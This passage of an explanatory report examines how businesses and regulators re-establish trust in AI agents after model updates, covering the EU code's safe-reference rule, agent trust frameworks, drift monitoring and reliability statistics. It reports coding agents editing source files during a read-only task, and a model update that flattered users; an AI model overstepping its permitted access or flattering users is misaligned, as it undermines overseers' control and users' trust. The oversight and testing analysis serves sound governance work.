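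Muse and colleagues then ran up to four problems from each group on the new version and used changes in the agent's behaviour to predict which groups it had got worse at. This generally worked better than picking groups at random. It was least reliable for the move from Sonnet to Opus, where the result depended heavily on the prediction method. That move is an upgrade within one model family, which is the kind of change companies make most often.

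### Replaying what the old model saw

A company may be tempted to save money by reusing the old model's intermediate work as well as its tasks. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, tested this with visual skills, which are programs that direct a model to zoom in on parts of a screenshot before it clicks. A skill that helps one model may hurt another, so somebody has to decide after each model change whether to keep it. Testing a skill properly takes two to four model requests per task. Zhang and colleagues tried a cheaper procedure:

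1. The new model clicks without the skill.
2. It clicks again after seeing the zoomed views that the old model chose, which takes one request.
3. On a sample of tasks, it runs the whole skill and chooses its own views.
4. The difference between steps 2 and 3 corrects the replay estimate. The researchers calculate this separately for groups of tasks, based mainly on whether the clicks in steps 1 and 2 agree.
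5. They keep the skill if its estimated effect is zero or better.

Suppose the new model succeeds on 80% of tasks without the skill and 74% with the old views, and choosing its own views adds 4 points. The skill's estimated effect is 74 + 4 − 80, or −2 points, so the company would suspend the skill.

The study covered five skills and two model changes, from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 and from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5. It used two benchmarks of desktop software, and the researchers fixed their decisions before testing them on applications they had held back. The skills had very different effects on the two benchmarks:

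| Benchmark | Success without skills (Sonnet, Opus) | Effect of skills on Sonnet (points) | Effect of skills on Opus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 74.0%, 76.0% | +10.4 to +17.7 | +12.5 to +16.7 |
| UI-Vision | 83.3%, 84.0% | −10.4 to −5.6 | −6.2 to 0.0 |

A skill's effect depended more on the type of software than on the model. No skill detectably switched from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, after a model change. The study therefore couldn't test the case where retesting is necessary, because methods that keep old decisions will look good whenever those decisions remain right. Some effects did change, by up to 6.9 points on the held-back applications, and the UI-Vision test was too small to reliably detect effects below about 4 to 8 points.

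Replay failed mainly when the old model had looked in the wrong place. In 3.7% to 18.4% of tasks, none of its zoomed views contained the target. On those tasks, the new model succeeded at most 9% of the time with the old views, but 21% to 45% of the time with its own. Replay could fail in the same way for an invoice agent. If the old model read only the first page and missed a credit on the third, a replay that supplies only the first page can't show whether the new model would have turned to the third.

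Correcting the replay estimate with fresh runs was not consistently better than running the skills afresh on a random sample at equal cost. For the change from Haiku to Sonnet on UI-Vision, even full retesting led to worse decisions than keeping the old decisions. In the retest, on 96 tasks from 12 applications, two skills seemed neutral or slightly helpful. On 24 other applications, the same skills lowered success by 5.6 and 10.4 points.

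That last result is a reason to be cautious about small test sets, but the study is weak evidence for trusting old decisions elsewhere, because both changes were to a larger model from the same provider. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a new release of the same model, a change of provider or a move to a smaller model, and they don't recommend replay as a general rule for decisions.

### New failures and rare failures

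A test suite built from the old version's mistakes can miss new kinds of mistakes. Suppose the old model struggled with handwritten amounts, so the company collected 50 handwritten invoices to test it. The new model reads them all correctly, but sometimes mistakes a supplier's monthly statement for an invoice and pays it. If the suite contains no statements, rerunning it won't reveal this error.

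Fresh, randomly chosen work is a better way to find such problems. If the new mistake affects 1 document in 200, a shadow run of 620 documents has a 96% chance of including at least one affected document. The run must also include documents that the old agent passed to staff, because a sample of only paid invoices would leave out the statements the agent correctly refused to pay.

Random sampling isn't practical for very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that an agent sends money to a fraudster less than once in 100,000 invoices, the company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. At 3 cents each, these would cost only $9,000, but the company receives about 9,200 invoices a year. It could generate artificial invoices, but the result would depend on how closely they resembled real ones.

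Targeted tests can help if the company knows what makes the failure likely. Suppose fraud of this kind always involves a change of bank details, which appears on 1 invoice in 500. If the new model correctly handles all 600 test cases with changed details, its failure rate on such cases is probably below 1 in 200. Its failure rate across all invoices is then probably below 1 in 100,000 (1/200 × 1/500). The company has reached its target with 600 tests instead of 300,000, provided the test cases resemble real fraud.

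This shortcut works only for dangers that the company has thought of. For other dangers, the company needs limits that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as code that blocks any payment to a bank account that staff haven't confirmed. Lonkar treats checks of this kind as mandatory, so a higher test score can't make up for a version failing one.

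## What rules have been written for AI models and agents that change?

A developer has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, and each business that runs agents on it has to decide what those agents may do without supervision. The European Union has detailed rules for developers, mainly about catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Businesses that run agents have mostly voluntary frameworks and proposals, which differ on whether a new model should inherit the old one's permissions.

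### The EU's reference models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the part on safety and security. When the code was published, the EU's AI Office was due to start enforcing the underlying rules in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

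The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four risks that every provider must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The chapter applies to models, whereas the AI Act's rule on substantial modification, described earlier, applies to high-risk systems.

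Before releasing a model, the provider must fully assess its risks and prepare a Model Report for the AI Office explaining why those risks are acceptable. The provider must normally also have independent experts evaluate the model. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so repeating them for every variant would be slow.

A provider may therefore do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the chapter calls the safe reference model. An earlier model can be the reference for a particular risk under these conditions:

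1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full assessment with acceptable results and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The chapter assumes that a provider knows enough about its own models. It assumes the same about another company's model only if the provider has everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's weights.

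The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
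3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

When judging these matters, the provider must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference. The chapter doesn't set a figure for the margin.

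If the new model qualifies, the provider doesn't have to arrange independent evaluations as part of the assessment, give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, update the Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. The provider must still do its own assessment and explain in the Model Report how both models meet the conditions.

A reference can lose its status, for example if researchers discover that it gives real help to attackers. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped for the newer model. But if the newer model's risks are no longer acceptable, a separate rule requires the provider to make them acceptable before continuing, by restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary.

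### Do equal scores show equal safety?

Measuring capability makes sense for some dangers. If a new model has less knowledge of how to grow pathogens than the reference model, it can't help an attacker as much, even if its safeguards are no better.

Loss of control and manipulation also depend on what a model tends to do. A new version could have the same abilities as the old one but be more likely to deceive users. The condition about known differences is meant to cover this, but a provider can meet it simply because it hasn't looked hard enough. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before its GPT-4o update in 2025, and a provider in that position might sincerely report that it knew of no relevant difference.

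The comparison of scores can also miss a real increase in capability. If both models score 50% on a benchmark of 500 questions and their errors are unrelated, the new model could still be about 5 percentage points more capable, at 95% confidence. To rule that out, the provider would need a larger test, or a new model that scored well below the reference model.

Chance can also keep a provider's model from qualifying. If a new model is only as capable as the old one and the provider compares them on ten independent benchmarks, the new one has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on any of them. The provider therefore needs to allow some tolerance for error, and the amount could decide whether a model qualifies.

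The EU's comparison checks whether the new model is more capable, because more capable models can do more damage if misused. An invoice company instead needs to know whether the new model is worse at reading invoices. A smaller, cheaper model could easily count as similarly safe under the chapter and still make more wrong payments.

### Can small increases add up?

A provider might treat a rise of up to one point on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge as minor. If it compares every new version with the same reference, minor changes can't add up to more than one point. If it compares each version with the one before, six minor changes could add up to six points.

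The chapter partly prevents this, because a model released after the chapter's publication can become a reference only once it has completed the full assessment. It is unclear whether a model that used the shortcut meets this condition. The rule on lost references mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that such a model does not. But a provider could argue that the exemptions are part of the process, so a model that properly used them has completed everything required.

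For each of the four named risks, the provider must define measurable levels, based mainly on capability, and describe the safeguards each level needs. These levels don't rely on comparisons, so they should limit the damage from small increases that add up. If a model reaches a higher level through a series of such increases, the provider has to respond even though none of them was large.

The case for using models from before July 2025 as references is the weakest, because they can qualify without a full assessment. It rests partly on their record in public use, which has not given the provider reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. But a year or two without a catastrophe is weak evidence about how likely one is, as with deaths in self-driving cars.

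### What makes a developer assess a model again?

Under the chapter, a provider must update its Model Report if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The examples include:

- a condition that the provider listed in advance as one that would invalidate its reasoning;
- a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools, perhaps after further training;
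- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- better evaluation methods, or evidence that the earlier assessment was inaccurate.

If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The provider may reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. This resembles aviation's treatment of unaffected areas and has the same weakness when applied to neural networks.

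The list of invalidating conditions is a good idea for an agent's operator to copy. When an invoice company stops approving payments in advance, it could write down that its reasons depend on the current model, the current payment limit and a mostly domestic mix of suppliers. A later manager would then find it harder to claim that a new model was a minor change.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code, so they share these triggers. Their own early frameworks relied more on "effective compute", the computation spent on training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, set the trigger at a fourfold increase or three months, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for evaluations after a sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning.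 A compute threshold alone would probably not have triggered a new evaluation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which changed the model's behaviour without a large new training run.

Anthropic has since introduced Risk Reports every three to six months in version 3.0 of its policy, according to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. The reports cover the models' capabilities, possible threats and safeguards. Outside experts must review the safety assessments under certain conditions. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July and still includes both the reports and the external review.

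OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU code and a California law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its model reports. The new framework still builds on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which relies on capability thresholds. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI has since called the original 2023 version of the *Preparedness Framework* obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

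A regular deadline can catch gradual changes that nobody thought important enough to report. But a provider may release several versions between deadlines, as OpenAI has done with chat-latest. A model can also become less careful without crossing a capability threshold. The EU code's trigger for changed tendencies could catch that, if the developer measures those tendencies.

### Levels of trust for agents

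The Cloud Security Alliance wrote the Agentic Trust Framework, mentioned at the start, for organisations that deploy agents. Its full performance requirements are:

| Level | What the agent may do | Minimum time at the level below | Accuracy required | Availability required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | None | None | None |
| Junior | Recommend actions, which a person must approve | 2 weeks | None | Above 99% |
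| Senior | Act within limits and notify staff afterwards | 4 weeks | Above 95% | Above 99.5% |
| Principal | Act alone within an approved area of work | 8 weeks | Above 99% | Above 99.9% |

The invoice agent is roughly at the Senior level. An agent needs at least 14 weeks to become a Principal, and one with an accuracy just above 99% could still make 45 wrong payments in 4,600.

Performance is one of five gates. The agent must also pass security checks, show a measurable business benefit, have no critical incidents at its current level and get approval from named people. For promotion to Principal, those people include the risk committee. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

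For a Junior agent, accuracy is the share of its recommendations that people accept. The Alliance lists approval fatigue among the risks at this level. Fatigue would also distort the accuracy figure, because a poor agent can reach 95% if tired reviewers accept nearly everything.

The Alliance describes one use of the framework, by a healthcare IT team that had a near miss with an automated process with too many permissions. The team's new agent spent two weeks only reading data and flagging problems. It then proposed repairs for four weeks, and a person had to approve each one. Staff accepted more than 95% of its proposals without changes. The case doesn't include unsupervised action or a change of model.

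The Alliance's article gives no rule for a change of model. RuleMesh, a company that sells compliance software, claims in its summary, *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), that such a change "resets the trust evaluation entirely" under the framework. RuleMesh is not affiliated with the Alliance, so an organisation should check the framework's specification before relying on this rule. If a reset meant starting again as an Intern, the invoice agent would need at least six weeks to regain permission to pay without prior approval.

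RuleMesh also ran a small experiment that supports rechecking an agent's permissions after a change. It asked three coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4, to evaluate a web application against 118 data-protection requirements. All three found the same critical gaps, but the Gemini and GPT agents also edited the application's source files, although the task was meant to be read-only. The experiment doesn't show whether the models or the scaffolds caused the edits, because the agents differed in both. But it shows that agents with similar findings can differ in whether they stay within their limits.

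The Cloud Security Alliance is still developing the framework. *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, which it released for open review in June 2026, makes the framework part of a wider system for governing agents.

### Suspending an agent when its model changes

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a much stricter rule for banks and other financial institutions, which already keep inventories of the statistical models they use, with a risk tier for each. The rule would add agents to the inventory and tie each agent's permissions to its entry, so that an agent without a valid entry can't run. An agent's tier would depend on how much harm it could do, how closely people supervise it and which tools it has.

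To enter service, an agent must pass tests for its tier. Tier 1 agents, which carry the most risk, face attempts at prompt injection and extreme values in their tool calls. They must also complete at least 500 sample runs, compared with 200 for Tier 2 and 50 for Tier 3. The institution uses those runs to build a baseline that the proposal calls the Golden Path:

1. The institution records the reasoning that the agent writes out in each run.
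2. An embedding model turns each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers.
3. The average of those lists, rescaled to a standard length, is the baseline g.
4. In service, the institution calculates the average p for the agent's recent runs, and measures the drift as

D = 1 − (g · p) / (|g| × |p|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. If they point in the same direction, D is 0. A moderate rise in D above the allowed limit leads to a human review. If D exceeds 1.5 times the limit, the system quarantines the agent and blocks every agent that depends on it.

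A new model version makes this baseline meaningless, because the new model may phrase the same reasoning differently. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require the institution to suspend the agent immediately, discard the baseline and recent data, and repeat the agent's tests. The agent returns to work only if it passes. Nobody may waive the rule for Tier 1 or Tier 2. A change to the agent's system prompt also requires new tests, and the agent is suspended if the change is unregistered.

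This clear rule prevents a manager from keeping an agent's permissions just because a deadline is close. But if a bank runs 17 agents on one model, a single release could suspend all of them at once. Staff at the invoice company would have to handle about 25 invoices a day until the agent passed. The company could shorten the interruption by testing the new version separately while the agent keeps using a pinned copy of the old one.

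The tests would still leave considerable doubt about reliability. The institution has to check at least 10% of the sample runs by hand, which is 50 of the 500 for Tier 1. By the rule of three, even if all 50 are acceptable, the model's reasoning could still be unacceptable in up to 6% of cases. The drift measure can't detect a mistake that the new model makes consistently and reviewers miss, because the institution builds the new baseline from that model's own runs, including the mistake.

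The rule also depends on detecting the change. The proposed system checks the model version through the provider's API, so it would have missed the 2025 faults in Anthropic's servers, for example, because the model versions stayed the same. The drift measure might catch a large change of this kind, but Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how it reached its answer.

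The only test of the system was a simulation of 17 agents that used artificial lists of numbers in place of real reasoning. When one agent was made to fail, the system blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. It also flagged all seven agents with added drift and none of the others. The simulation did not include a change of model version.

### Restoring trust by replaying old cases

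An essay by shyanming in *Earned, Not Configured* proposes that when an agent's model changes, its record should not count as valid evidence until the company has run past cases through the new model and compared the results. The essay rejects a full reset because it throws away months of evidence and discourages companies from upgrading. It also rejects full inheritance, which treats the record as if the scaffold had earned it alone. It cites one builder of database software who issues certificates for a particular combination of procedure and model, and repeats the tests when the model changes.

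The essay also separates an agent's current level of autonomy from the highest level it may ever earn. The company sets the maximum according to how hard the agent's actions are to undo, while the agent's record determines its current level. For example, the invoice company might decide that no agent may ever pay a new bank account without approval. That limit is based on the possible loss, so it needn't change when the model does. But permission to pay familiar suppliers is based on the old model's record, so the new model has to earn it again.

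shyanming expects recertification to be cheap because the company already has the cases, and suggests rerunning the record's "greatest hits". But old successes alone can't reveal new kinds of mistakes, so the company would also need recent cases and invoices the old agent refused to pay.

Shajari's map of which evidence depends on which component would allow more selective testing. It could save a lot of work after a change to one tool, but less after a change of model, because most evidence about an agent's judgement depends on the model.

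### Trust that fades with time

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It gives each agent five scores between 0 and 1, based on tamper-evident logs. The scores measure whether the agent's confidence matches its results, whether it asks for help at the right times, whether it finishes its tasks, how rarely it has to undo its own actions, and how well it adapts after a refusal.

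Every score starts at 0.5 by default. If the agent is inactive, the score moves back towards 0.5, with a half-life of 30 to 60 days depending on what the score measures. Once the agent has completed at least 20 sessions and met the other requirements, the system can recommend more authority, but a person must approve it. An operator may let the system make some minor reductions in authority automatically.

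Sato's scores are attached to an agent's registered identity. They are updated when a session finishes, the agent has been inactive for a period, the scoring parameters change, or the scores are rebuilt from the logs. Replacing the model doesn't trigger an update, so the new model keeps the old one's scores unless the operator registers a new identity.

As a result, a month of inactivity can lower an agent's score more than a new model does. Suppose the invoice agent has a score of 0.95 for rarely undoing its actions. If the company switches it off for 30 days and then restarts the same model, the score falls to about 0.73. If the company instead replaces the model overnight, the score stays at 0.95. The break is a reason for some doubt, because suppliers and tasks may have changed, but a new model is usually a better one. The draft could treat a change of configuration as a reason to lower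 the scores or mark them as uncertain.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Does a new model trigger a check? | What must it pass? | What may it do meanwhile? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (European Commission) | Yes, before release | A risk assessment, with fewer outside checks if it is similarly safe | The provider can't release it | The provider, which reports to the AI Office |
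| Agentic Trust Framework (Cloud Security Alliance) | Not stated in the Alliance's article; yes, according to RuleMesh | Five gates for each promotion | Whatever its level allows | Technical and business owners, joined by security staff and a risk committee at higher levels |
| Recursive Governance (Narayanan and Nagaraj) | Yes, at once | All the tests for its tier | Nothing | The system suspends it, and passing the tests restores it |
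| Replay of past cases (shyanming) | Yes | A comparison on old cases | Not specified | A named person approves any rise in autonomy |
| Progressive Trust (Sato) | Not among the listed triggers | No new test | Everything the old model could do | A person approves any rise in authority |

None of the rules for agents includes the middle course of returning an agent to human approval while it is being tested. The Agentic Trust Framework could easily add this, since its Junior level already requires human approval. The invoice agent could keep preparing payments under the new model while staff approved or rejected each one, and those decisions would begin its new record. This would take more staff time than letting the agent continue without approval, but less than suspending it.

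Only the EU code has the backing of a regulator and the signatures of most leading developers. Outsiders may still struggle to find out how often developers use its shortcut, because developers don't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies. The evidence for the Agentic Trust Framework is one described deployment, and the evidence for *Recursive Governance* is a simulation. The case for certifying a procedure and model together rests on one builder's practice, and Sato's scheme is a draft that expires in March 2027 unless he renews it. None of this evidence includes an agent's failure rates before and after a model change, so it can't yet show which rule would prevent the most wrong payments.

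## Do frequent updates make earned autonomy unworkable?

The argument that frequent updates make earned autonomy unworkable rests mostly on how long a reliability record takes to build. By the rule of three, a company needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000. An agent that does 100 tasks a day needs 30 days to reach that number, but showing a pfd below 1 in 10,000 takes 300 days. The invoice agent handles about 25 invoices a day, so it needs 120 days to show the 1 in 1,000 figure and more than three years to show 1 in 10,000. If every new model resets the count, a company that updates often may never reach the number of tasks it needs.

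Fixed probation periods have the same problem. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, an agent needs at least 14 weeks to reach the top level. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus in 2026, six to ten weeks apart, judging by their earliest retirement dates, which seem to fall a year after release. If the invoice company installed each version on its release day and restarted the agent as an Intern every time, the agent would need six weeks to regain permission to pay without prior approval. It would then keep that permission for four weeks at most and never reach the top level.

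### How long a version lasts

A company can skip new versions, though, and keep the one it has until the provider withdraws it. The table shows how long seven versions last, and the lowest failure rate an agent could demonstrate by the final day, at 95% confidence, if it never failed. OpenAI's release dates and the end date for GPT-5.3 Chat come from endoflife.date, a volunteer-run tracker, and the end date for Gemini 4 Argon comes from Releasebot. The other dates come from the providers' pages.

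| Version | Available | Days | 1 task a day | 25 tasks a day | 100 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug to 8 Oct 2026 | 56 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 470 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct to 15 Dec 2026 | 63 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 530 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May to 8 Oct 2026 | 142 | 1 in 47 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 4,700 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 3 Mar to 10 Aug 2026 | 160 | 1 in 53 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 5,300 |
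| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 to 5 Aug 2026 | 365 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 to 30 Nov 2026 | 427 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 14,000 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 to 11 Dec 2026 | 491 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 16,000 |

Two of Google's versions don't last 98 days. Neither was a preview, and Tech Dev Notes (2026), which tracks changes to Google's documentation, recorded no shutdown date for Gemini 3.7 Flash when the model came out. A customer who chose it in August could not have known it would last eight weeks. The three longest-lived versions in the table, from Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted a year or more. The objection is therefore strong for a company that always wants the newest model or depends on a line of short-lived models, and much weaker for one that changes models once a year.

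The table flatters the agent in one respect, because the company would complete its evidence on the day it lost the model. What matters is how much of a version's life is left once the agent has proved itself. If the company requires N clean tasks, the agent does v tasks a day and the version lasts L days, that share is

1 − N/(v × L).

For the invoice agent and a target of 1 in 1,000, N is 3,000 and v is 25. On Claude Opus 4.1, the agent would have spent a third of the year under supervision and the rest working autonomously. On Gemini 3.7 Flash, the result is negative, so the agent would never have earned autonomy.

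The company can do better by starting the new count before it stops using the old model. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027 and recommends Claude Opus 5.5, which came out 122 days before that date. A company that began shadow running on the day Opus 5.5 was released could compare the new model's decisions on about 3,050 invoices, just enough to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. For GPT-5 and its recommended successor the overlap is 73 days, which would support about 1 in 600. For Gemini 4 Argon it is 35 days, or about 1 in 290. These figures assume the company starts as soon as the successor is released. Anthropic gave notice for Opus 4.5 two months after releasing Opus 5.5, so a company that waited for the notice would have only half the time.

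### When every agent changes on the same day

A provider's update affects every agent that uses the model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending all requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and also replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash. Platforms between the provider and the customer also switch their customers to different models. Retell AI (2026), a platform for building phone agents, scheduled an automatic move of its customers from four older Claude and Gemini models to newer ones on 25 May.

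Suppose a company runs 20 agents, and any model update has a 5% chance of seriously damaging an agent's work. If the agents use unrelated models, a round of updates will damage one agent's work on average, and staff can take over for it. If they all use one model and share its faults, there is a 5% chance that all 20 fail together and otherwise none do. The average number of failures is the same, but the company may not survive 20 failures at once. An individual agent's reliability record doesn't measure this risk, because it shows how often that agent fails, not whether the others fail at the same time.

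When all 20 agents change at once, returning them to human approval also takes more staff time. If each agent does 25 tasks a day and a review takes three minutes, this creates 25 hours of work a day, enough for three full-time reviewers. The company could spread its agents over two providers, but it would then have to test two sets of updates.

According to Releasebot's copy of the announcement, Google told users of Gemini 4 Argon that existing integrations would keep working after it moved them to Gemini 4 Carbon, because the two models accept requests in the same format. Google also warned that Carbon may think for longer on complex tasks, and advised customers to check their timeouts. An invoice agent whose scaffold times out after 30 seconds could start failing on difficult invoices, and every other agent built that way could start failing on the same day.

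### Keeping the old version

The simplest option is to freeze the model and keep the record. If an agent has a very clean record, an upgrade would improve little on the work it already does. If its true pfd is 1 in 2,000 and a new model would halve that, waiting six months would mean about one extra wrong payment. The bigger loss is in work the old agent can't do, such as the invoices it passes to staff. The company could give those to the new model and leave the rest with the old one, if it is willing to maintain two configurations.

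A company that freezes its model also keeps the model's known flaws. Anthropic's scheme includes a "legacy" stage, in which a model stays available but gets no more updates. If someone discovers a way to trick the old model with instructions hidden in an invoice, the company using it has to block the attack with other software or switch models early.

The published retirement dates may not apply to a company that buys access through another company. GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop Claude Opus 4.6 from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September, five months before the earliest date Anthropic might retire it. Pioneer (2026), a smaller platform, gave three days' notice in August that it would stop serving several models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which was less than three months old and which Anthropic will keep until at least May 2027.

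OpenAI says some developers may be able to get dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely, though it has to maintain the serving software. But the model is only one part of the configuration. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its Agent Builder and its hosted evaluation tools, so a customer that had kept the same model might still have had to rebuild its scaffold and move its tests.

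A company that puts off updating still has to switch models eventually, and the jump is larger when it does. Moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 skips four releases. The company tests once instead of five times, but the old model's record is probably less relevant to the new one.

### Carrying trust across the change

Discounting the old record avoids a complete reset, but the discount compounds when updates are frequent. Suppose each version handles m clean tasks before its replacement, and each update multiplies the weight of everything before it by w. The company's total evidence at the end of a version's life approaches

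m + wm + w²m + … = m/(1 − w).

With an update every eight weeks, the invoice agent adds 1,400 payments per version. At a weight of 0.25, its evidence never exceeds about 1,870 payments, however many years it works. At 0.5 the limit is 2,800, short of the 3,000 it needs for a claim of 1 in 1,000. The evidence passes 3,000 only if the company can justify a weight above 0.53 at every update, and even then it falls back below 3,000 each time the model changes.

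Another option is to trust the developer's process for producing updates, as self-driving companies in effect do when they pool miles across releases. The evidence for trusting it is the record of past updates, which is short. Someone who began with Opus 4.5 and installed every later version had gone through five updates by the end of September 2026. If none of them caused a serious regression on the company's invoices, the chance of one at the next update could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 5% would take 59 updates without a serious regression, or about nine years at that pace. The process would also have to stay the same throughout, which is unlikely because AI developers often change their training methods. Developers test their models far more widely than any customer could, so their process deserves some credit, but the GPT-4o update that led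 the model to flatter users had passed OpenAI's standard evaluations.

Customers could build evidence faster by sharing it. If 100 companies with similar invoice agents pooled their results, they would have data on 3,000 payments in little more than a day and on 30,000 in 12 days. They would need to define failures in the same way and be willing to admit them. Some company would also have to switch to the new model first, and every company would prefer to wait for the others. Automatic rerouting makes this harder because it switches all the companies that have waited to the new model on the same day.

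Pooling can hide a problem that affects only a few members. Suppose the new model misreads 1 invoice in 20 at one company in a hundred, because of an unusual layout, and makes no mistakes elsewhere. The pooled failure rate is 1 in 2,000, which is within a target of 1 in 1,000, yet that company makes more than one wrong payment a day. Shared results are most useful for catching faults that affect everyone, so each member still needs a trial on its own invoices.

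### Limits that don't depend on the model

A company can also base the agent's freedom on controls that stay the same when the model changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's framework calls for several of these: limits on the size of each transaction and on total impact, an automatic halt after repeated failures, and a way to undo actions where possible. If these controls keep the possible loss small enough, the company can let an unproven model act, because it is relying on the controls rather than the model's record.

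Such limits are hard to tighten without blocking legitimate work. If the average invoice is £600, the agent pays about £15,000 a day, so the daily cap must be higher, perhaps £20,000. If a fault goes unnoticed for ten working days, that cap would still allow £200,000 in wrong payments.

Delaying payments briefly gives staff time to notice that a new model has clearly broken, but it is poor protection against a model that has become slightly worse. Suppose the company holds each payment for two days and checks five a day at random. If the new model gets 1 invoice in 5 wrong, the company has an 89% chance of seeing a mistake before the first payments leave the bank. If it gets 1 in 100 wrong, that chance is only about 10%.

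The block on unconfirmed bank accounts helps more because it changes how much a mistake costs. A duplicate payment to a familiar supplier usually comes back as a refund or credit, whereas money sent to a fraudster is usually lost. The drawback is that staff must confirm every new supplier, and the agent never earns the right to do it alone.

### A short return to supervision

The remaining reply is to return the agent to human approval for a while after each change. How long this should last depends on the stakes. Suppose a review takes three minutes of staff time and costs £1.50. Reviewing a payment is worthwhile as long as the expected loss from not reviewing it is higher, that is, as long as

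pfd × cost of a wrong payment > cost of a review.

If we ignore the agent's record from before the update and start with a uniform prior, its expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) after n payments without a mistake is 1/(n + 2). A review therefore costs more than it is expected to save once n exceeds roughly the cost of a mistake divided by the cost of a review.

| Cost of a wrong payment | Clean payments before reviews stop | Time at 25 a day |
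|---|---|---|
| £60, if the supplier returns most of the money | 40 | Less than 2 days |
| £600 | 400 | 16 days |
| £60,000 | 40,000 | More than 4 years |

In the middle case, a company that changes models once a year would review 400 of its roughly 9,100 invoices, or about 4%. If it installed a new version every eight weeks, it would review about 2,600, or 29%. Frequent updates add review work, but the company would still avoid reviewing about 71% of its invoices.

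The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every mistake, but tired reviewers miss some. It also uses the average loss, so a company that couldn't survive one very bad payment should review for longer. However, giving the old record even a modest weight would shorten the review period, and at low stakes might remove the need for it. Reviewing a few dozen payments would still be sensible, because it takes little effort and rules out a model that has failed completely.

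This is close to what practitioners recommend. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) collects seven technology leaders' views on the problems of 2027, including model changes and agents' permissions. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare answers, speed and cost before switching. Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before the old model's retirement date.

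It is less clear how many companies follow this advice. Google and Retell AI move customers to replacement models automatically, so agents keep running even if nobody has tested them on the new model. On OpenAI's community forum, a discussion about replacing GPT-5 mini was still active on 13 November 2026, four weeks before that model's shutdown. In four weeks, the invoice company could collect about 700 shadow decisions, enough to support a pfd below 1 in 230.

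### Volume, severity and long tasks

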